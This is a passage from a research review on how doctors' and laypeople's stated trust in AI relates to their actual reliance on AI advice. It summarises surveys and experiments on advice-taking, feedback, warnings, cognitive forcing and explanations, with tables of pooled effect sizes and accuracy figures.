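The same 57 people gave all these answers, so the differences come from the kind of patient they had in mind. Asking only whether they trusted AI would not have revealed these differences. Only 22 of them (39%) had used AI in their clinical work, so most were imagining the situation. In the interviews, 10 of the 11 clinicians preferred alerts that let them opt in to the AI's suggestion, although the mock-ups they compared also differed in other ways. The sample was a small group of volunteers from one health system, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

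### How many doctors use AI

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February, 72% of US doctors who answered a question about AI in their practice said they used it for at least one purpose, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gave a figure of 81%, but this includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

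Much of this use involves little or no advice on decisions. The most common purpose was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%). Only 17% of the doctors used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. A doctor may let AI draft a letter but not want its help reading a scan, so the headline figure is a poor guide to how many doctors use AI for advice.

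The press release linked the rise in use to growing confidence in AI's clinical advantages. The share of doctors who thought AI gave them at least some advantage in caring for patients rose by 11 percentage points, from 65% in 2023 to 76% in 2026, while use rose by 34 points. Most doctors already saw some advantage in 2023, when only a minority used AI. Use may have grown since then more because tools improved or became more widely available than because doctors changed their minds. The survey can't separate these explanations, and changes to its questions make the years hard to compare exactly. Doctors' good opinion of AI also doesn't show that it helps. Health workers in Nigeria, for example, praised AI advice that didn't help.

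### Does trust come before use?

Two answers on a questionnaire can be highly correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose general enthusiasm for technology has a correlation of 0.7 with both people's scores for trust in a tool and their scores for intention to use it, and nothing else connects the two. Trust and intention will then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, although making someone trust the tool more would not change what they intend to do. A habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements regardless of their content would have a similar effect.

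Even if trust does affect people's intention to use AI, it might not affect their behaviour. Rehman surveyed 345 university-educated adults who had used automated decision support and concluded that trust translates cognitive evaluations into "reliance", but the survey measured only their intention to rely. Lee and See had already pointed out that people may intend to rely on a machine and be unable to. People may also use tools they would rather not, as general practitioners do with awkward software.

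Using AI may also lead professionals to trust it. Tun and colleagues found that training and familiarity were among the factors that shape trust, and people usually become familiar with a tool by using it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites a 1989 suggestion that depending on automation raises trust because people want to trust whatever they depend on. Nearly all the pharmacists in Xie and colleagues' survey had used an AI system, so their trust could have come from using it, or from continuing to use it after others had stopped.

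A better test would ask people about trust before a tool arrives, then use computer logs to count who opens it and how often. Researchers rarely do anything like this. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of those 57, 41 asked people to rate their trust or something close to it, such as their willingness to use the system, while only 17 observed behaviour such as overriding the AI. Strong and colleagues concluded that the studies could not show the size, or even the direction, of the gap between stated trust and reliance.

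### Stated trust and observed behaviour

Research on older kinds of automation provides more evidence about behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, meaning how much people used or followed an automated system. The average correlation across people was "quite low", so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

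An earlier review of the same question, in Patton's dissertation, found an average correlation of 0.15 between trust and dependence. Trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in dependence between people (0.15 squared). If scores followed a bell curve, the more trusting of two randomly chosen people would also be the one who depended more on the automation about 55% of the time. With the correlation of 0.73 between trust and intention in Dingel and colleagues' review, the more trusting person would have the stronger intention 76% of the time.

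The correlations behind the average range from −0.23 to 0.71. The studies closest to adoption, which measured how much people chose to use the automation, had between 6 and 23 participants, and their correlations covered that whole range. These studies are too small and their results too inconsistent to show whether trust affects the choice. Most of the other evidence concerns whether people agreed with a system that was already running.

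Trust may affect behaviour even when the correlation between them across people is low. If everyone in an experiment uses the same machine, differences in their trust scores may mostly reflect how each person interprets the questions. Patton and Wickens found that when experimenters made the automation more reliable, both trust and dependence rose, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. Someone who looked only at the ratings would therefore have overestimated how much behaviour had changed.

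More specific questions about trust seem to predict behaviour better. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* examined 146 people who had disagreed with an AI about how urgently a patient needed care. Whether they followed its advice correlated at 0.35 with trust on a scale designed for AI health advice, 0.24 with trust on a standard scale of trust in automation, and 0.07 with a general tendency to trust. The last figure is compatible with no relationship. A survey that asks doctors whether they trust AI in general may therefore reveal little about what they will do with a particular tool.

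Even when trust predicts reliance, it may not predict good decisions. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far dermatologists followed the AI. Those with more trust were more likely to accept correct advice, but less likely to resist wrong advice.

People may also lose trust in an AI without changing how they use it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and concluded that drops in reported trust do not consistently lead to matching drops in reliance. Only one of the six deliberately introduced AI errors, and in it reliance fell less than trust. In another, telling people that a decision was risky affected their stated trust more than their behaviour.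 The other four did not measure changes in reliance, so the conclusion rests on two studies, but it fits what Patton and Wickens found. Continuing to rely on a system after losing some trust in it is not always a mistake, because an AI that is less accurate than its users thought may still be more accurate than they are.

### Trust and the first step

Trust could strongly affect whether people start using AI, even if it explains little about how they use it afterwards. Experiments that show every participant the AI's advice can't measure this effect, because participants see the advice whether they trust the AI or not. In a hospital, a doctor who strongly distrusts AI might never open the tool, and so would not appear in data on how people respond to its advice.

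Patton's own experiments partly support this reply. In one, participants managed a simulated warehouse and could choose whether to use automation. They used it more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves. On this account, adoption depends on how people compare the tool with their own ability, so a radiologist might think highly of an AI and still not use it. A survey that asks only about trust in the AI would miss people's confidence in themselves. Strong and colleagues also call trust a precondition for uptake, but they say this when explaining why trust matters, and the studies they reviewed do not establish it.

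The reply is most plausible when professionals are free to choose whether to use AI. Often, though, a hospital buys a system that displays its advice automatically, so the doctor's trust has little effect on whether the tool is there. At that stage, the trust of managers and purchasing committees matters, but these surveys mostly leave them out. Staff who distrust the system may, for example, ignore its alerts or work around it informally. Newton and colleagues found reports of such workarounds five or more years after systems arrived.

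Doctors may also be willing to use a tool because they trust whoever vouches for it. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% said it was important for a trusted body to check a tool's safety and effectiveness and keep monitoring it. More doctors were concerned about patient privacy with AI tools from outside their institution (71%) than with tools it provided or sponsored (42%). Doctors also ranked clear rules on liability first among the regulatory measures that would make them more likely to trust and adopt AI. A hospital could address these concerns by testing its tools, controlling where patients' data go and agreeing who is liable for mistakes, without first improving its doctors' opinion of AI.

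## Laboratory experiments: when people follow AI advice and whether decisions improve

In laboratory experiments, researchers show AI advice to every participant and can choose how often it is wrong, which a hospital can't do with real patients. Most participants are laypeople recruited online, who earn a few pounds or dollars for judging things such as faces, hotel reviews and meals.

### Measuring how far advice moves people

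The standard design is the one that Schemmer and colleagues used, with a first answer, the AI's advice and a final answer. When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a participant moved towards the AI's number:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used this measure when they asked people to estimate the number of jellybeans in a jar, with advice from the LLM GPT-4o. One jar held 856. If a participant first guesses 600, the AI advises 800, and the participant settles on 700, the weight of advice is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5. It would be 0 if the participant had kept the first guess and 1 if they had adopted the AI's number.

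The measure shows how much the advice influenced an answer, but not whether the answer improved. If the AI had advised 400 and the participant had moved from 600 to 500, the weight of advice would again be 0.5, but the final answer would be further from 856. The measure also becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first guess. One participant went from 600 to 4,480 after the AI advised 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues left out such extreme values when they analysed the weights.

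The measured rate of reliance also depends on how much movement towards the advice researchers count as reliance. When the advice clearly differed from their first guess, participants moved at least slightly towards it in 79.7% of trials, more than halfway in 60.7%, and almost all the way in 32.7%.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known early experiments concerned statistical forecasts. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants choose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's future predictions or a human forecaster's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it over a less accurate human, even if they had watched it beat the human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

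In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016, journal version 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then looked for a remedy in three studies. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were more willing to use the imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This finding is about adoption rather than the quality of decisions. People can easily make a good forecast worse by adjusting it, so letting them adjust it improves decisions only if they would otherwise have ignored the algorithm and made even less accurate forecasts.

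In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

The findings of appreciation and aversion are compatible if people start with high expectations of an algorithm and lower them after seeing it make a mistake. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), which reviews this research, reports that people often expect algorithms to be nearly perfect but quickly lose trust after even a minor error. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) adds that people may doubt whether an algorithm can learn from its mistakes.

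Whether people follow an algorithm also depends on whom it is compared with. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes research in which the wording used for the human and the algorithm affected how competent each seemed, and so which one people followed. An algorithm may seem better than a stranger's guess but worse than a specialist's opinion. People are also warier of algorithms in subjective or emotional matters, according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), because they think algorithms overlook individual circumstances. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to choose one forecaster, whereas people who give weight to advice can compromise between it and their own judgment.

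### Attitudes to AI and the quality of decisions

A more recent experiment found little sign of either tendency. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people 80 faces, 40 of them real and 40 computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction of whether it was real. Some participants believed the predictions came from an AI, and others believed they came from people. The researchers had made them up, and exactly half were right. On average, participants agreed with 48.4 of the 80 predictions from the supposed AI and 46.9 of those from the supposed humans, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

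Participants agreed with 76% of the right predictions and 43% of the wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues took this to mean that people used the guidance strategically, but people who ignored it would produce a similar pattern. In an earlier study with the same set of faces, people without guidance were right about 67% of the time. If the new participants had ignored the guidance and been equally accurate, they would have agreed with 67% of the right predictions and 33% of the wrong ones. The guidance therefore seems to have raised agreement with both right and wrong predictions by nine or ten percentage points. Overall accuracy was 66%, about the same as without guidance.

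People also misjudged how much they relied on the guidance. Those who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 70% for those who said they had not used it.

After the task, participants answered questions about their general attitudes to AI. Among those who saw the AI guidance, people with more positive attitudes were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. The researchers measured this ability with *d′*, a score on which 0 means no ability and 3 is close to perfect. The AI group averaged 0.87, and each one-point increase in positive attitude on a five-point scale was associated with a score 0.19 lower. For someone with no bias towards either answer, a drop of that size from the average would reduce accuracy from roughly 67% to 63%.

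The relationship appeared only on the scale of negative statements about AI, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". People who disagreed with these statements did worse, but agreement with the positive statements on the other scale was not related to performance. Among participants who saw human guidance, neither attitudes to AI nor trust in other people had this relationship with performance. The researchers did not change anyone's attitudes, so the result can't show that warmth towards AI caused the mistakes.

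Whether trust in AI improves decisions also depends on how good the advice is. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*, describe an earlier experiment in which people with more trust in automation gained more from AI help. In Pearson and colleagues' experiment, the guidance was no more accurate than chance, so people who were more willing to follow it were unlikely to benefit and could do worse.

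People notice the quality of AI advice to some extent. In other experiments that Kokje and colleagues describe, participants followed more accurate systems more often, even though they did not know how accurate the systems were. But they also followed a system more often when researchers merely claimed it was more accurate.

### What happens on average

Individual experiments differ so much that pooling them is useful. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together.

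| Comparison | Pooled Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation: people with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy: people with AI against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy when people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice improved people's performance with an effect size (g) of 0.64, meaning the typical person with AI did better than about 74% of people working alone. But on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

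The last two rows show that this average combines opposite results. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design and AI accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, but accepting all its answers would have raised it to 73%. People could have reached 69% without any skill at telling good advice from bad, because anyone who settled disagreements at random would score between 55% and 73%. Random choices can't explain the 90% accuracy in the bird task, where people must have accepted many of the AI's corrections and rejected many of its mistakes.

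Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This hypothesis is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Tasks at which people beat the AI may differ in other ways, such as how easily a person can see that an answer is wrong.

The type of task mattered too. Synergy was negative when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and positive when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The positive result rests on only 34 effect sizes, and its confidence interval includes zero. Showing participants the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference on average.

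The averages are poor predictors of how any particular system will perform. About 98% of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only some of it. Their experiments also predate the AI models now in use. As AI improves, synergy will probably become rarer, but people should still gain from advice, because augmentation was larger in experiments where the AI alone outperformed people alone (g = 0.74).

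This matters less when law or ethics requires a human to decide, because the organisation can't choose the AI alone. The useful comparison is then between a person with AI and a person without it. An organisation that could automate the decision should instead ask whether the person adds anything. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average synergy was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they are weak evidence of a benefit.

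### Learning from outcomes

Participants may do badly because they have no chance to learn when the AI is reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only 10 had a condition in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

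Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy with and without this feedback.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (Hedges' g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the model. The overall difference between studies with and without feedback was uncertain, but it was clearer among studies with explanations, where feedback was associated with an increase of 0.60 (credible interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the actual outcomes. For instance, a participant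 might learn that the AI tends to be wrong when it gives a certain reason.

None of the studies randomly varied whether participants received feedback, so the studies that provided it may also have used easier tasks or better explanations. The direction of the effect did not change when Berger and colleagues accounted for each of the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined. Even so, the most favourable result is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero.

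The finding might also have limited use at work. Berger and colleagues note that people learn best when feedback is prompt and accurate and the case contains clues to the right answer. But a doctor may not learn a patient's outcome for months, if at all, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

### Whether participants could have known better

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best choice. All 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, such as over-reliance. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only seven did so in every condition.

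In one example experiment, people decide whether to book a flight after an AI predicts whether it will be delayed. The researchers tell participants how accurate the AI is but not how often flights are late. In a simplified version, suppose the AI correctly identifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and that booking a late flight is as bad as missing a punctual one. If half of all flights are late, a warning is right 80% of the time, and people should heed it. If only one flight in ten is late, a warning is right just 31% of the time, and people should book anyway. Participants who don't know how often flights are late can't know whether to follow the AI, but the researchers might still record them as over-relying or under-relying on it.

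Payment can cause a similar problem. Only seven of the 39 studies judged people's answers by the same rule that determined their pay. Participants who earn a flat fee have to guess how much effort the researchers want and which mistakes they consider worse. Pearson and colleagues, for example, paid all participants £5 regardless of performance and did not tell them that half of the guidance was wrong.

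Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can still show whether AI advice made people more accurate, so their objection does not undermine the average gain from AI advice. It does weaken the claim that people failed to reach the AI's accuracy because they were biased or irrational. Researchers can also still count how often people follow wrong advice, but a high count may reflect the instructions as much as the people.

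In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI that displayed its confidence. Accuracy rose by 20% when the confidence was well calibrated, but by only 2% when it was not. People tended to accept confident advice even when it was wrong. When the confidence was miscalibrated, they also tended to reject correct advice that came with low confidence. They seem to have used the displayed confidence as intended, so whether it helped depended on how well it was calibrated. Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiment on predicting incomes found no such gain from showing confidence, so the benefit may depend on the task.

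People might also behave differently when the stakes are higher and the tasks more realistic. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent studies in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* and argue that this research largely overlooks realistic decisions.

### Making people think before they follow

Feedback is often unavailable, so researchers have also tried changing when and how the advice appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people form a general idea of how competent the AI is and follow it accordingly, rarely examining each recommendation. They tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts this habit at the moment of decision. Checklists and a deliberate pause before a diagnosis serve the same purpose in medicine.

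In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

The three forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once, though participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. The designs helped most among people who enjoy mental effort, and these people may have needed the least help. Participants liked and trusted the more effective designs less, so a company that chose its design based on users' reported trust might have picked one that led to more over-reliance.

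Buçinca and colleagues combined the results of the three designs, so it is hard to tell which of them worked. Spillner and colleagues tested one of them separately, making people answer before they saw the AI's prediction, and it had the opposite effect. They asked 298 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, with an AI that was correct for 11 of 15 students. For comparison, about half of the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 58% higher for those who had to answer first.

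Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case became more open to the AI's view. The workflow had no overall effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the problem. But the AI was wrong about only four students, and every participant saw the same four, so the result might not apply to other mistakes. The finding also suggests that asking for a first answer, as the standard experimental design does, may alter how people respond to the advice.

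Kokje and colleagues tried two other arrangements, with an AI that was right 92.5% of the time about whether two photographs showed the same person. In one experiment, 80 participants saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the pairs and had to request it for the rest. They requested it only 26.5% of the time. Without it, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but made more of their own on pairs the AI had judged correctly. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

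In another experiment, 86 participants judged some pairs with the AI's answer in view. For other pairs, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. When shown a differing answer, they changed their own 43.6% of the time. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice or showing it selectively can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

The results of this experiment are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. When participants saw the AI's answer only after a disagreement, they rejected correct answers in 4.0% of all decisions, compared with 5.6% when the answer was always in view. But they shared the AI's mistakes slightly more often, in 2.8% of decisions compared with 2.1%. The AI did not prompt participants to reconsider when they had already made the same mistake. With the answer shown only after a disagreement, participants were right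 93.2% of the time, marginally more than the AI alone but not significantly more than when they always saw its answer.

### Warnings on LLM advice

Many chatbots display a reminder that they can make mistakes. Bo and colleagues tested such a warning and two more elaborate measures on 400 people. Besides the jar task, participants answered difficult logic questions like those used in US law-school admissions. They first answered alone, then saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers arranged for about half of the advice on the logic questions to be wrong.

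One group saw the advice unchanged. A second group saw it with a sentence reminding them to verify the information. For a third, the researchers highlighted the words the model was uncertain about. A fourth received the reasoning but had to work out which answer it supported. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
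|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced over-reliance. People also followed less of the right advice, but the sample was too small to rule out chance for that drop. Only the reminder seemed to help people tell good advice from bad. It widened the gap between the two columns from 10 percentage points to 27.

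That result needs caution because Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without adjusting for the chance that one would look significant by luck. The reminder also did not significantly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad in the jar task. None of the measures significantly raised final accuracy on the logic questions. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if people had chosen the right answer whenever either their first answer or the AI's was correct. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a reminder that appears on every answer.

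The trade-off was clearer in the jar task when participants had to finish the AI's calculation themselves. The share who moved at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when it was helpful and from 85% to 57% when it was unhelpful. Many people apparently chose to ignore the advice rather than do the arithmetic.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose highlighting had the same effect on 100 yes-or-no decisions in which a person and an AI disagreed. People would follow right advice less often by 14 percentage points and wrong advice less often by 18. If the AI were right in 50 of the disagreements, people would avoid nine mistakes and make seven new ones. If it were right in 80, they would avoid about four and make about 11 new ones. An experiment that makes half of the advice wrong can therefore make a warning look more useful than it would be with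 a better AI. Kokje and colleagues make a similar point about face matching, where the best systems are so accurate that rejecting their correct answers is the greater concern.

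## Experiments on explanations: when they help and when they mislead

A general warning can make people more careful with AI advice, but it doesn't show them which recommendation is wrong. An explanation might show them. In this research, an explanation is any material given with a recommendation to show why the AI made it. Users who can see the AI's reasons can judge them and trust the AI only when it deserves trust. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes the hope that people will become sceptical when an explanation doesn't "make sense". The field that pursues this hope is called explainable AI.

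### Four ways to explain a recommendation

Suppose an AI examines a photograph of a mole, classifies it as melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) and recommends an urgent referral. The table shows how a system might explain this.

| Type of explanation | What the user sees | How the user could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature highlights | A heat map marks the mole's lower edge as the area that most affected the classification | Look at whether that edge is suspicious |
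| Similar cases | Photographs of three confirmed melanomas that resemble the mole | Compare them with the mole |
| Counterfactual | With a smoother edge and a single colour, the AI would have classified the mole as harmless | Judge whether the edge and colour should settle the question |
| Written reasons | A paragraph states that the mole is lopsided, has a ragged edge and contains several colours, which are signs of melanoma | Look for each sign and judge whether it is strong enough to matter |

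Feature highlights, similar cases and counterfactuals are the most common types of explanation in decision support, according to *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). LLMs have made written reasons common too, since they usually give some justification even when the user asks only for an answer.

An AI's written justification may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that an LLM's text instead describes why the answer is supposed to be correct. They watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, and nine took its responses to be at least partly an account of how it had worked. Someone deciding about the mole more urgently needs to know whether the stated reasons support a referral.

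### Explanations and trust

People tend to trust AI slightly more when it is more explainable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20. They call this moderate in their summary, but it is weak on the scale they use in the paper, where moderate starts at 0.3. Explainability would account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Results also varied widely between studies, and a pooled correlation can't show that explanations caused the trust.

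Explanations appear more helpful in studies of doctors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted the AI more and were more confident in their own diagnoses when it explained its classifications. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a positive effect reported in 24 of the 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust and 23 of the 34 that measured decision-making. Only six studies measured safety, of which two found a benefit and two found harm.

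A count of positive studies doesn't show how large the benefits were. Higher trust is also an odd measure of an explanation's success, because a good explanation of a wrong recommendation should make people trust that recommendation less. If an AI is often wrong, explanations that work as intended could lower average trust and still improve decisions.

### Explanations and performance

Haag pooled 33 experiments that measured how often people chose the correct option, for example when judging whether a review was genuine. The analysis includes two comparisons that are easy to confuse.

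| Comparison | Pooled Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI without explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same comparison, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same comparison, only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The typical person who had an AI's advice with explanations did better than about 70% of people who had no AI, but better than only about 54% of people who had the advice without explanations. Nearly all of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice. A company that tested its explained AI only against unaided staff could easily credit the explanations with a gain that the advice alone would have produced.

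Even the gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking, for example, whether it assigned people to groups at random and kept eligible participants in the analysis. Studies with less risk of bias found smaller effects, and the effect among the low-risk studies could easily be due to chance. Their results don't rule out a small benefit.

No type of explanation clearly worked best. The estimates were 0.11 for feature highlights, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences were not significant. Haag suggests that an explanation has to suit the task, so the same heat map might help with one decision and not with another. The analysis had no separate category for written reasons, and it covered only performance during the task, not what people learned for later. The results are compatible with Berger and colleagues' finding that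 explanations help mainly when people also learn the correct answers.

Experiments that separate right advice from wrong advice mostly suggest that explanations improve people's decisions when the AI is right and worsen them when it is wrong. These effects can offset each other, so an average close to zero does not necessarily mean that explanations hardly affect decisions.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

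By 2020, many studies had reported that people decided better when an AI explained its advice. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in these studies the AI alone had done better than people working with it. Explanations could therefore have raised people's scores just by making them agree with the AI more often, as in the earlier examples with fake hotel reviews.

Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as people. Their study had 1,626 participants and used the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, as well as beer and book reviews that people judged as positive or negative. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw highlighted words or written reasons, some of which came from human experts.

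People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Adaptive explanations, which gave reasons for only the AI's answer when its confidence was high and also for the alternative when its confidence was low, did not significantly improve final accuracy either.

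Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, found a similar pattern among 257 Chinese medical students, who each worked through 15 written cases (3,855 decisions in total). For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw a recommendation from the LLM GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. They earned more for putting more points on the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time.

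Half of the students saw only the AI's recommendation, and the other half also saw reasons for it. For example, the AI might recommend a diagnosis because the patient had pain in the lower right abdomen and a high white blood cell count. According to the paper's abstract, explanations raised the probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. The paper's main table gives 6.3 and 4.9 points instead. The table fits better with the overall gain of about three points that the researchers report, but both effects have the same direction in the abstract and the table.

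The effects were much larger when the student and the AI began with different answers and one of them was right.

| Student's first diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Probability on the correct diagnosis, without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |

Students who saw explanations accepted more of the AI's corrections but gave up more of their own correct diagnoses. They still did better overall, like the doctor in the earlier worked example whose trust rose without any improvement in judgement. Based on the figures in the paper's main table, explanations would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time, assuming the effects stayed the same.

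Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the changes students made. Without explanations, students given right advice behaved as if the AI were 84% accurate, and those given wrong advice behaved as if it were 76% accurate. With explanations, these figures rose to 88% and 79%. Students already gave the AI too much weight without explanations, and explanations increased that weight by roughly the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong.

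Showing probabilities for several diagnoses instead of a single answer did not remove the problem. Khanna and colleagues propose giving explanations only when the AI's confidence is above some threshold, and they estimate this would be worth 25% to 40% more than always giving them. They did not test such a system, and it would help little if the AI were often confident and wrong.

### Sources and contradictions

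Kim and colleagues then tested which parts of an LLM's response could make people more selective. They asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant saw answers from a fictional LLM called Theta, half of which were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
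|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People followed wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants apparently could not tell a good justification from a bad one. When they rated how well Theta had justified each answer on a seven-point scale, explanations without sources averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

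Sources increased agreement with Theta's right answers and reduced agreement with its wrong ones. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened the sources answered correctly about 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened them may already have been more careful. They still usually got these questions wrong, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, whereas LLMs sometimes cite pages that don't support their answers or don't exist.

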